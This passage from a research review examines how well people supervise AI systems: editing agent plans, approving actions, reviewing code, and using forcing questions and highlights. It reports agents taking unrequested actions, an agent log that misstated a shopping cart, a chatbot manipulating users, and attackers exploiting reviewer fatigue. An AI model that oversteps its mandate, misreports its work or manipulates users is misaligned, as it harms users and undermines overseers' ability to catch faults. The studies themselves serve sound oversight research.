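People also found faults by looking at the data, which doesn't require editing control. They used the side panel to query the data 82 times, mostly to understand what it contained. They read the code and opened the intermediate tables with all three interfaces, so the conversational one may have put them at less of a disadvantage than their ratings of control suggest.

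People who noticed an error sometimes hesitated to correct it in the step where it began. For example, an analyst might fix the rating column in the third step of the Nivea task, then realise that the first step leaves out the sub-brands. If the analyst corrects the first step, the AI regenerates every later step without the ratings fix. The software keeps the old version in a separate tab, but the analyst has to redo the ratings fix and read the new code.

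One participant discovered this when an edit disappeared. Others avoided changing early steps because they didn't want to lose later work, or because they would have to reread everything after a small change. One wanted the interface to highlight the parts a change had made invalid instead of regenerating all of them. Splitting an analysis into steps gives people more places to correct it, but the early corrections, which affect the most work, can also take the most effort.

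An earlier system avoids some of this. In *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023), the user edits a plain-English explanation of a database query, and the AI regenerates only the part that was wrong. This leaves the rest of the query unchanged, but the AI can still misunderstand the edit. In one simulated case, the instruction was to keep categories whose total therapy cost exceeded 1,000, but the AI chose a filter for individual records instead of totals.

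The code GPT-4 Turbo wrote also appeared not to follow some edited assumptions, so an analyst who corrects the brand assumption still has to check that the code includes the sub-brands. Several participants preferred to see a result before editing anything, and one expected errors in the code even when the plan looked reasonable.

### Later experiments

Newer AI systems still make silent errors in data analysis. *Fail Loudly* (2026) reports that one data analysis agent delivered plausible but wrong results in 405 of 1,054 tasks. A different system, which automatically checks individual operations, did so in 289. Human reviewers therefore still have many errors to catch, but none of the later experiments below repeats the 2024 comparison with a sample large enough to be conclusive.

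The largest of them, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people find errors more easily when they can step through an AI's reasoning. The analysis covered 125 students, who each checked ten solutions to school maths problems. Some students read plain text, while others used one of three interactive displays.

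On average, students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with plain text and between 80.6% and 85.6% with the interactive displays. But nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. The interactive displays may simply have made students more willing to call a solution wrong.

Students also had to identify the faulty step, which is harder to do just by being suspicious. They succeeded 66.1% of the time with plain text and between 79.3% and 85.2% with the interactive displays. This is reasonably good evidence that a clearer presentation helps people locate errors, but it isn't evidence about editing, because the students couldn't change the solutions. The interactive displays also added summaries and colour-coded numbers. In addition, the students could find the errors from the problem and the solution alone, whereas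 the analyst in the Nivea task has to look in the dataset.

Results are less encouraging when people have to judge assumptions. In Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues' *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people judged answers that an AI agent had found by browsing the web. One interface showed them a record of the agent's actions, and the other added a read-only list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked to the evidence.

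Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly without the list (72.9%) and 37 of 48 with it (77.1%). Going by the published averages, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct judgements came from sound answers that people had wrongly rejected without the list. People who caught an error did so faster with the list, in an average of 230 seconds rather than 271. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the list, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 without it.

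The same researchers had previously shown the agent's work as a flowchart. Participants often accepted wrong answers because the overall process seemed reasonable. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks differed. Steps can make an analysis easier to follow, and a reviewer may take that as a sign that it is correct.

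People without technical training may get even less from seeing the steps. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in AI analyses of sales data. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered bonuses to the best performers. Dividing the explanations into clear steps substantially improved detection of only one flaw, in which the AI tested a single price when it was supposed to find the best price within a range. Eight of nine people noticed this with the steps, compared with five of ten in an earlier survey without them.

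That flaw was visible in the explanation. Participants more often missed things the AI had left out, and in the earlier survey nobody identified the extra variables it should have considered. Leaving out the sub-brands in the Nivea task is a similar omission, and a clearer list of the steps taken might not reveal it.

Splitting a task can be worthwhile even if people don't catch more errors, because they may catch them sooner. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants checked the work either at several points during the task or only at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

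The saving was about 29% when the error came early, because the agent had less work to redo. When the error came late, intermediate checks made the task slightly longer. Most participants agreed that the checks reduced errors, but the researchers report no detection rates to confirm this. Their method for choosing when to ask for a check assumes that people always judge the work correctly, so it can't predict what happens when they approve a faulty step.

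In these later experiments, finer control most clearly helped people fix problems that had already been pointed out. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared two interfaces that used the same AI method to warn people about suspicious steps in a data analysis. In one, people could revise the step directly from the warning, while in the other they had to find the relevant context and make the change elsewhere. Only five people used each interface, but those who could revise the step in place fixed an average of 2.8 warnings, compared with 0.8 for the others.

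Both groups still completed nine of their ten tasks successfully, so the extra repairs didn't measurably improve the final result. People asked for seven revisions in response to warnings about how the AI had tested its predictions, which usually had an obvious fix. They asked for only two in response to warnings about what the data meant, although unchecked assumptions about the data's structure were the AI's most common mistake. Correcting those assumptions takes knowledge of the data, such as knowing that a brand has several names.

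## Editing an AI agent's plan and approving its actions

When an AI agent pays bills or books flights, a fault the user misses may lead to a payment or a ticket that can't easily be undone, whereas an analyst who misses a faulty assumption can correct the resulting table by running the analysis again. Many agents therefore let people edit the plan or approve actions one at a time before the agent carries them out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of control with 248 people.

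### Two ways to control an agent

Participants worked through six everyday tasks with a simulated assistant: exchanging currency, repaying a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Three of its six plans were flawed.

Half of the participants could edit the plans, and the other half had to use them as they were. Within each half, some supervised the agent while it carried out the plan and others let it run automatically. This gave four groups of 60 to 64 people.

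Each plan was a numbered list of main steps with details beneath them. People allowed to edit the plan could add, delete or reword a step, or split one main step into two. Splitting mattered because the agent turned each main step into exactly one action.

People who supervised execution saw each action before it ran, with details such as the currency and the amount. They could let it proceed, tell the agent what to change, or override it by choosing another action from a list and filling in the details themselves. If they didn't like the result, they could give feedback and have the agent try the step again.

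Most people used these controls. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one. Of the 124 who supervised execution, 114 intervened at least once, and together they specified 445 actions by hand.

He and colleagues scored the results in three ways:

- **Plan quality** ran from 1, for a plan that left out part of the task, to 5, for one that covered every requirement in full detail. A plan that covered the task but broke the rule of one action per main step scored 2.
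- **Execution accuracy** was the share of attempts that ended in the correct result. Harmless extra actions, such as a second flight search, didn't count against it.
- **Calibrated trust** was the share of correct trust judgements. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They were right if they trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored less. A similar question covered the execution.

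### Faults fixed and sound plans damaged

The table gives execution accuracy for each task.

| Task | Fault | No control | Supervision only | Plan editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Two transactions in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Repair | Unnecessary last step | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
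| Alarms | None | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | None | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Japan trip | Sound plan, but agent chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 US dollars. The plan put both transactions under one main step, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Nobody got the right result without plan editing, compared with 10% to 13% of people with it.

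The agent's plan for the alarm task was already perfect, and letting people edit it lowered accuracy from 95% to 75% when the agent executed the plan automatically and from 89% to 82% when people supervised the execution. Plan editing made a statistically significant difference to accuracy only on the currency and alarm tasks.

Supervision helped most with the Japan trip, where the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Accuracy on that task was 3% to 6% when the agent ran automatically and 22% to 23% when people supervised it. Across all six tasks, the differences between the four groups were not significant.

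Neither kind of control improved calibrated trust overall. Calibrated trust in plans averaged about 50% in every group. For the three flawed plans it was between 3% and 27%, because most people trusted them.

But this measure is somewhat harsh. Trusting the credit card plan counted as a mistake because the plan scored only 3, yet it led to the right result 78% of the time without human help. The measure also counted trust in the Japan plan as correct, although the trip usually went wrong.

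People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and editing lowered their confidence in the plans. People who supervised execution reported more effort, and supervising lowered their confidence in the execution. Lower confidence would be useful if people doubted the faulty work in particular, but there is little sign of this in the trust scores.

### Why most people missed the faults

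Even with both kinds of control, 87% of people failed the currency task. The plan listed both transactions with the right amounts, so comparing it with the request would not have revealed the fault, which lay in how the agent would carry out the plan. To catch it, participants had to remember the tutorial's rule of one action per main step and apply it to a plan that looked complete. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

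People who could only supervise the agent might have noticed that it never sold the dollars, but the software did not let them add a step at that stage.

In the Japan task, the agent proposed selecting route 1 when route 2 was the right one. To notice the mistake, a person had to check the routes against a request with seven stops and several dates. Reviewing the plan beforehand couldn't reveal it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise argues that, with agents in general, a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of an action.

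Participants also had little reason to be thorough. The tasks weren't their own, and the bonus was five pence for each good plan or correct result. One said they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

The edits that damaged the alarm plan correspond to false alarms. The plan's average quality fell from 5 to 4.3 in one editing group and to 4.8 in the other. Some of the drop may have come from accidental edits rather than from participants wrongly suspecting errors, since one click on the delete button removed a step and everything beneath it. Participants asked for an undo function.

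The accuracy figures don't directly measure the hit rate or the false alarm rate. They leave out faults that people noticed but failed to repair, and needless edits that did no harm.

### How many plans must be flawed for editing to help?

If plan editing repairs some flawed plans and spoils some sound ones, its average effect depends on how common flawed plans are. Let p be the share of plans that are flawed, g the gain in accuracy when people can edit a flawed plan, and l the loss when they can edit a sound one:

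average change = p × g − (1 − p) × l

The change is zero when:

p = l / (g + l)

The currency and alarm tasks give two estimates:

| | Gain on flawed plan (g) | Loss on sound plan (l) | Break-even share (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic execution | 0.10 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Supervised execution | 0.13 | 0.07 | 35% |

Letting people edit every plan would help on average only if at least about two-thirds of plans were flawed under automatic execution, or about a third under supervised execution. Supervision may lower the threshold because people can repair damage they did while editing. But the supervising group had also damaged the alarm plan less before execution began, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

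The calculation assumes that these two tasks represent flawed and sound plans in general, that every failed task is equally bad, and that people would edit the same way however common flawed plans were. It leaves out the time spent editing.

The second assumption matters most for a reliable agent. If one plan in ten is flawed, editing with supervised execution is worthwhile only if an unrepaired fault does at least five times as much harm as a spoiled plan. With automatic execution, it has to do at least 18 times as much. That could be true of a mistake in a large bank transfer, but probably not of one in setting an alarm.

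The choice of tasks also makes a big difference. Averaging across the three flawed plans, and separately across the three sound ones, gives a break-even share of about 26% with supervision. With automatic execution there is no break-even point, because editing lowered average accuracy on the flawed plans too. These estimates are all rough. For example, the 10% gain on the currency task comes from about six people.

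### Planning with coding agents

Newer studies of shared planning mostly involve programmers, who can judge a plan better than the public can. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) asked 16 developers to plan two new features for an unfamiliar program. For one feature, the developers used the built-in planning mode of a coding agent, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. For the other, they used an editor that picks out the plan's assumptions and decisions and lets people reject them, comment on any passage or change the text directly.

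Developers felt more in control with the editor than with the built-in mode (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3). Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with the editor and 8.2 with the built-in mode, including the agent's revision time. With the editor, developers made 15 requests to correct or add to what the software should do, compared with 7, and 20 requests for tests or other evidence, compared with 6.

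They left 56 comments but edited the plan directly, the finest control available, only twice. The eye surgeons likewise changed more drafts by instructing the AI than by typing. A comment lets the agent carry a change through the rest of the plan, which is often easier than finding every affected line.

The extra requests suggest more careful review, but Felder and colleagues planted no faults, so nobody knows what share of faults the developers caught. Agents then carried out all 32 plans, and every resulting program passed the researchers' tests, as did 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan. The tests were too easy to separate the two methods, and they missed at least one serious failure, a program that lacked the planned web and mobile changes.

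Developers did no better on a comprehension quiz after using the editor, but they were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan on its own. Their greater willingness would be a good result if the plans had improved, but we can't confirm from the tests that they had.

A plan can also get through both the plan review and the code review without anyone examining it properly. Five of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed beforehand had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the code later or could reverse the changes. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. According to Felder and colleagues, some of these developers, by contrast, assumed that the agent had followed the approved plan and spent less effort reviewing the code.

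### Approving one action at a time

Many agents also ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of plans. Plans contain more to disagree with, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that people read plans more carefully. Approval rates for plans also vary between products. Felder and colleagues cite a deployed coding tool, HULA, whose users approved 82% of plans.

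As with code suggestions, the approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully people review. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

About 17% of testers refused a dangerous command when it came early in a session, and about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop examining new ones. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been answering faster from the start.

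Anthropic used these results to argue for its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The experiment gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or the automated check. Simon Willison, a software developer, agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the automated check would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

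People did much better in an experiment with fewer and clearer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

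The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the requested ones. If blocking counts as flagging, the hit rate is 0.60 and the false alarm rate is 0.06, which gives a d' of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7. They could distinguish the two kinds of action fairly well but leaned toward allowing actions.

Yan's participants did better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because Yan described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were unrequested, and participants had only 18 decisions to make. Their true hit rate may be even higher, because some unrequested actions were arguably helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved.

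Another group wrote their own rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, they told the agent whether to go ahead, ask first or never do it. This gave them more say over how the agent worked, but the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who approved each action individually.

Participants who wrote rules for the agent mostly postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Participants who had to review every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Yan's experiment can't show why the rates differed, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. Participants reported feeling highly in control under every arrangement, even though some arrangements protected them better than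 others.

People can also protect themselves by stopping the agent when something looks odd. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. Supervision made them less likely to fall for these designs in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. Stopping the agent works well when abandoning the task does little harm, but it leaves the task undone.

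The content of an approval request affects what people can catch. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. Uninformative requests contributed to 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

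*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in current products show only a raw command on one line. Requests to approve plans or file changes usually give more information. Splitting an agent's work into single commands may therefore remove the context people need to judge it.

An attacker could also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers wearing reviewers down with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

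### Checking what the agent has done

Reviewing the agent's work afterwards gives people more context, but they still have to know what to check. Before their experiments with finished answers, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, a web agent. Users could edit its plan and take over its browser, and it needed their approval for irreversible actions.

One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those users noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

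An agent's log may also be wrong. In a pizza-ordering task, the log recorded three items added to the cart. The user believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. Reading the log more carefully wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) counted missed errors most directly. They gave 36 programmers short tasks and an agent that wrote the code. Participants could edit the code freely, run their own tests and question the agent. In some tasks, the code passed the automatic checks but contained a planted defect. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects (39%).

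Most of them did more than glance at the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, they made at least one check beyond the required ones. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the other 43 cases went wrong:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that would reveal the defect | 5 |
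| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Better editing tools could have helped directly in only the last four cases. In the others, the programmer didn't know there was anything to fix. For example, one billing program ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

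Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. Typing was also a poor sign of careful review. Participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, and 43% when they missed it.

Seeing a failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, so the pattern is only suggestive.

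Halfway through the study, participants learned how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the defects before this and 51% afterwards, though practice may explain part of the improvement. They made extra checks in about 92% of cases both before and after the feedback. However, they tested a risk specific to the task in 63% of cases afterwards, up from 50%, and recognised the defect in 54%, up from 31%.

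## Questions a reviewer must answer before accepting a draft

Many of the programmers who missed a planted defect had checked the code, but only in general ways. Cognitive forcing functions, which make people reason about the AI's output before they continue, might prompt more specific checks without giving them more editing control. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to avoid settling on a diagnosis too soon.

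### Asking, deciding first or waiting

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing functions with 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

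In the ordinary designs, the advice appeared at once, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. The forcing designs gave the same advice and explanation but changed when people saw them:

- **On demand:** people had to click a button to see the advice.
- **Update:** people made their own choice first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
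- **Wait:** the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people decide how far to follow an AI from a general impression of how good it is, and rarely examine each explanation. Someone who has already made a guess can compare the AI's advice with it.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice: followed it on which ingredient to replace | No advice | 64% | 48% |
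| Wrong advice: picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: also picked the best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing functions made people significantly less likely to follow wrong advice about which ingredient to replace. But the share who followed the AI's whole suggestion, including the replacement, fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Even with forcing functions, people given wrong advice did much worse than people who had no AI.

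Forcing functions also didn't improve overall performance. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary advice and 67% with forcing functions. This loss was small, but the AI was right on three times as many questions as it was wrong, so the loss cancelled most of the gain. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also interprets the experiment as showing less reliance on both correct and wrong advice.

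If choosing a different ingredient counts as flagging the advice, the hit rate rose from 0.36 to 0.52 and the false alarm rate from about 0.28 to 0.33. Sensitivity (d') therefore rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. People may have become somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, as well as more willing to reject advice overall, but the averages are too imprecise for us to be sure.

Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex than the ordinary ones. On questions with wrong advice, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least. But the average difference in liking was small and not statistically significant (3.6 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.8 for the ordinary ones). The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other in effectiveness or popularity.

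The benefit also depended partly on whether people enjoy effortful thinking (psychologists call this need for cognition). Among the higher-scoring half of participants, fully correct answers to questions with wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the other half, they rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both halves improved by a similar amount at picking the right ingredient. Enjoying effortful thinking did not protect people by itself, because with ordinary advice the higher-scoring half followed the AI to the wrong ingredient more often (77% compared with 50%).

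### From an assignment to a judgement

Choosing an ingredient is much simpler than reviewing a long draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. 45 people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, 50 answered what-if questions, 59 answered both kinds and 60 answered neither. Sessions lasted about an hour. GPT-4o, an older model, had written the plans and drafts beforehand, so everyone reviewed the same ones. Three of the five plans contained a planted fault, which carried over into the draft.

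In the second task, the participant plays a researcher who has to tell a design team what users think of a productivity app, based on nearly 1,000 words of reviews. Many reviews praise the app's appearance, but others complain that notes don't sync and reminders disappear.

The participant clicks a button and receives a six-step plan, followed by a draft of about 520 words. The plan's fifth step is to emphasise the positives that users commonly mention, and the draft accordingly describes a largely positive experience and dismisses the problems as "minor friction points". The participant then rates how ready the plan and draft are, from 1 to 5.

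Participants in the assumptions group must choose at least one step and identify the assumptions behind it. For the fifth step, the suggested answers are that highlighting positives maintains the team's confidence and matters most, or that a balanced view is more persuasive. Participants can tick either or both, or write another answer. The what-if group picks the most critical step and describes what would happen if it failed or changed. The combined group answers the assumptions questions and then the what-if questions, while the control group just presses "Proceed".

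Everyone then rated the work's readiness again and wrote feedback on how to improve it, or said they had none. Ghosh and colleagues offered a bonus for good feedback. No group could edit the plan or the draft.

### Which questions helped?

The researchers compared each person's written feedback with the planted faults. They counted accepting a faulty plan or draft as overreliance, and rejecting a sound one as underreliance.

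| Measure | Order of the groups | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Lowest with assumptions, highest with what-if | Assumptions and what-if (V = 0.19) |
| Underreliance | Lowest with assumptions, highest with no questions | None |
| Correct judgements | Most with assumptions, then both, none and what-if | Assumptions and what-if (V = 0.12) |
| Changed readiness rating | Most with assumptions, fewest with no questions | Assumptions and none; assumptions and what-if (V = 0.12 for each) |
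| Workload of the task | No clear order | None |
| Mental demand of the questions | Lowest with assumptions | Assumptions and both (r = 0.12) |
| Helpfulness of the questions | Highest with both | Both and assumptions (r = 0.17); both and what-if (r = 0.10) |

V and r measure effect size, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so these effects are all small. For overreliance, a V of 0.19 corresponds to a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points if the overall rate was between 20% and 80%.

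Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions questions reduced overreliance most effectively without adding to the workload. But the main test shows only that people who answered assumptions questions overrelied less than people who answered what-if questions. They didn't differ significantly from people who answered no questions. Since the what-if group had the highest overreliance, part of the gap may be because what-if questions were unhelpful or distracting. The test also treats each person's three judgements as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

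A second analysis, which accounts for repeated judgements by the same person, gives the opposite order. Adjusted accuracy is 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both kinds of question, 52% for no questions and 58% for what-if questions. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the two analyses as consistent.

The most likely explanation is that the second analysis accidentally coded wrong judgements as right ones. It also shows open-minded people being less accurate, and people in general being more accurate on the faulty drafts than on the sound ones, although the simple averages show the opposite. If the coding was reversed, the assumptions group was wrong 33% of the time and the control group 52%, which would be a substantial benefit. But the paper reports conflicting significance tests for that comparison too, so it is uncertain whether the assumptions questions are better than no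 questions.

The assumptions questions may also have hinted at the error, as well as making people think. For the review task, the answer about a balanced view nearly reveals what is wrong with the fifth step. Like a warning in InkSync, it gives the reviewer a reason to doubt one particular part of the work. The what-if questions used the same wording for every task and contained no such hint, so a participant who thought the first step was the most critical might never have examined the fifth.

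In separate interviews, 12 people tried both kinds of question and also reviewed without questions. The questions often sent them back to plan steps they had skipped and source material they had barely read. This is probably useful, since a reviewer can't tell from the draft alone how many users complained. One participant didn't know where to start checking the review task until the assumptions questions led them to examine a specific step.

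### Feeling helped and being helped

Participants rated the combined questions most helpful, but people who answered both kinds did not overrely significantly less than any other group. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that two sets of questions may have divided people's attention. A designer who relied on users' ratings would have chosen the longest version without good evidence that it helped people catch more faults.

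The paper also says that users found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumptions questions. The ratings don't support this, because the difference wasn't significant. In the interviews, six people preferred the assumptions questions overall and four preferred the what-if questions. Some described the what-if questions as deeper but more tiring, and one said they "interrupted my thought process".

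People in Buçinca's experiment tended to dislike the designs that helped them, while Ghosh's participants liked extra questions that brought no measurable benefit. Users' opinions can therefore mislead a designer in either direction, but they still matter because people may switch off a feature they dislike.

Buçinca's experiment is the better evidence that people can reject more errors without extra editing control. Participants could choose any ingredient in every design, and only the timing of the advice changed. Neither experiment compared answering questions with editing. A study that did so would need four groups, with people answering questions about a plan, editing it, doing both or doing neither. Without such a study, we can't tell whether the people who failed to repair an agent's plan by editing it would have done better by answering questions.

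### When people reject good advice too

A forcing function can reduce overreliance just by making advice harder to use. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer logic questions from the American law school entrance test and estimate the contents of jars from photographs. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Buçinca's update design uses the same sequence, so the experiment tested the effect of adding further obstacles.

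Some participants received advice that left out the final answer, so they had to work it out from the reasoning. Others received the answer directly, with a standard reminder to verify it. In the table, rejecting unhelpful advice counts as a hit and rejecting helpful advice counts as a false alarm. The table also gives the resulting d'. For the jars, any movement towards the AI's number counts as following the advice.

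| Task and form of advice | Unhelpful advice rejected | Helpful advice rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jars: direct answer | 15% | 9% | 0.30 |
| Jars: answer left out | 43% | 33% | 0.26 |
| Logic: direct answer | 44% | 34% | 0.26 |
| Logic: answer left out | 63% | 42% | 0.53 |
| Logic: direct answer with reminder | 56% | 29% | 0.70 |

With the jars, leaving the answer out of the AI's advice made people reject far more unhelpful advice, but they were no better at telling it from helpful advice. They used the AI less, perhaps because finishing the calculation seemed like too much trouble. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer.

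Results were better on the logic questions, but only the reminder, the least demanding of the changes, significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice. The reminder had no clear effect on that balance with the jars, and Skitka's students did not measurably benefit from seeing "Verify" beside each instruction, so it would be unwise to expect much from reminders in general.

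The assumptions group had the lowest rate of underreliance, so Ghosh's participants showed no sign of becoming too suspicious. However, only two of the five tasks had sound drafts, and one of those was a 45-word library notice meant as a warm-up.

### Longer answers and repeated use

Making people write something doesn't reliably help. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by steering them to a more expensive hotel with a lower rating. People without any protection followed its recommendations 71.7% of the time. A dismissible warning reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which didn't differ significantly from either other rate.

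With only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that writing made the warning worse. The researchers suggest that composing a reply may distract people from the message they should be examining, but they didn't measure attention. Tao's students, by contrast, adopted fewer flawed suggestions when they had to justify each decision in writing. This may be because justifying a decision requires a reason for accepting that particular suggestion, whereas people can answer a more general question without examining the work.

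The time these measures take also adds up. A 30-second wait before each suggestion comes to 50 minutes over 100 suggestions. Ghosh's questions might take less time than that for a single important report, but a reviewer with dozens of routine drafts would soon be tempted to rush through the questions. The software accepted any answer, so a reviewer in a hurry could tick a box and move on.

None of these experiments shows whether the benefit lasts over months of use. Buçinca's took 15 minutes on average, Bo's about ten, and Ghosh's an hour. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed reminder. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles of language models in people's decisions, cites findings that forcing functions can worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026)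 recommends ways to design experiments on repeated use.

With repetition, reviewers could also get into the habit of asking themselves these questions. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) describes a tool that asked people questions but left the writing to them. After losing access to it, they had a moderate tendency to recall its style of questioning or ask themselves similar questions, averaging 4.9 on a seven-point scale. This result is self-reported and doesn't show that they caught more mistakes.

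Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This would save time and might keep people from answering automatically. But the system would have to predict which cases those are, and if it classified faulty work as safe, the reviewer would get that work without a question to answer.

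## Marked words and AI critiques that point to possible errors

A system that questions reviewers only about doubtful drafts has to guess which drafts are doubtful. Software can also guess which parts of a draft are doubtful, then highlight words that are likely to be wrong or write a critique, a comment describing a suspected fault. A highlight on "12 May" in the supplier email would make the wrong date easier to notice but no easier to change.

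### Highlighted words in translations

Professional translators often correct machine translations instead of starting from scratch. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 24 of them correct translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts, and everyone could edit them freely. Six translators saw no highlights, while three other groups of six saw highlights from different sources:

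- **Earlier edits:** words that at least two of three other translators had changed in the same text. The researchers treated these as the best case.
- **Error detector:** words that a model trained on human judgements of translation errors picked out.
- **Model uncertainty:** words for which the translation model's probabilities varied most when it ran ten times with random parts of it switched off.

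The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers and missing negatives. Afterwards, other translators counted the errors that remained in a sample of the texts.

| | No highlights | Earlier edits | Error detector | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors highlighted | None | 65% | 62% | 100% |
| Planted errors detected | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Italian: share of text changed | 5% | 12% | 16% | 13% |
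| Italian: major errors left | 19 | 6 | 28 | 42 |
| Dutch: share of text changed | 14% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
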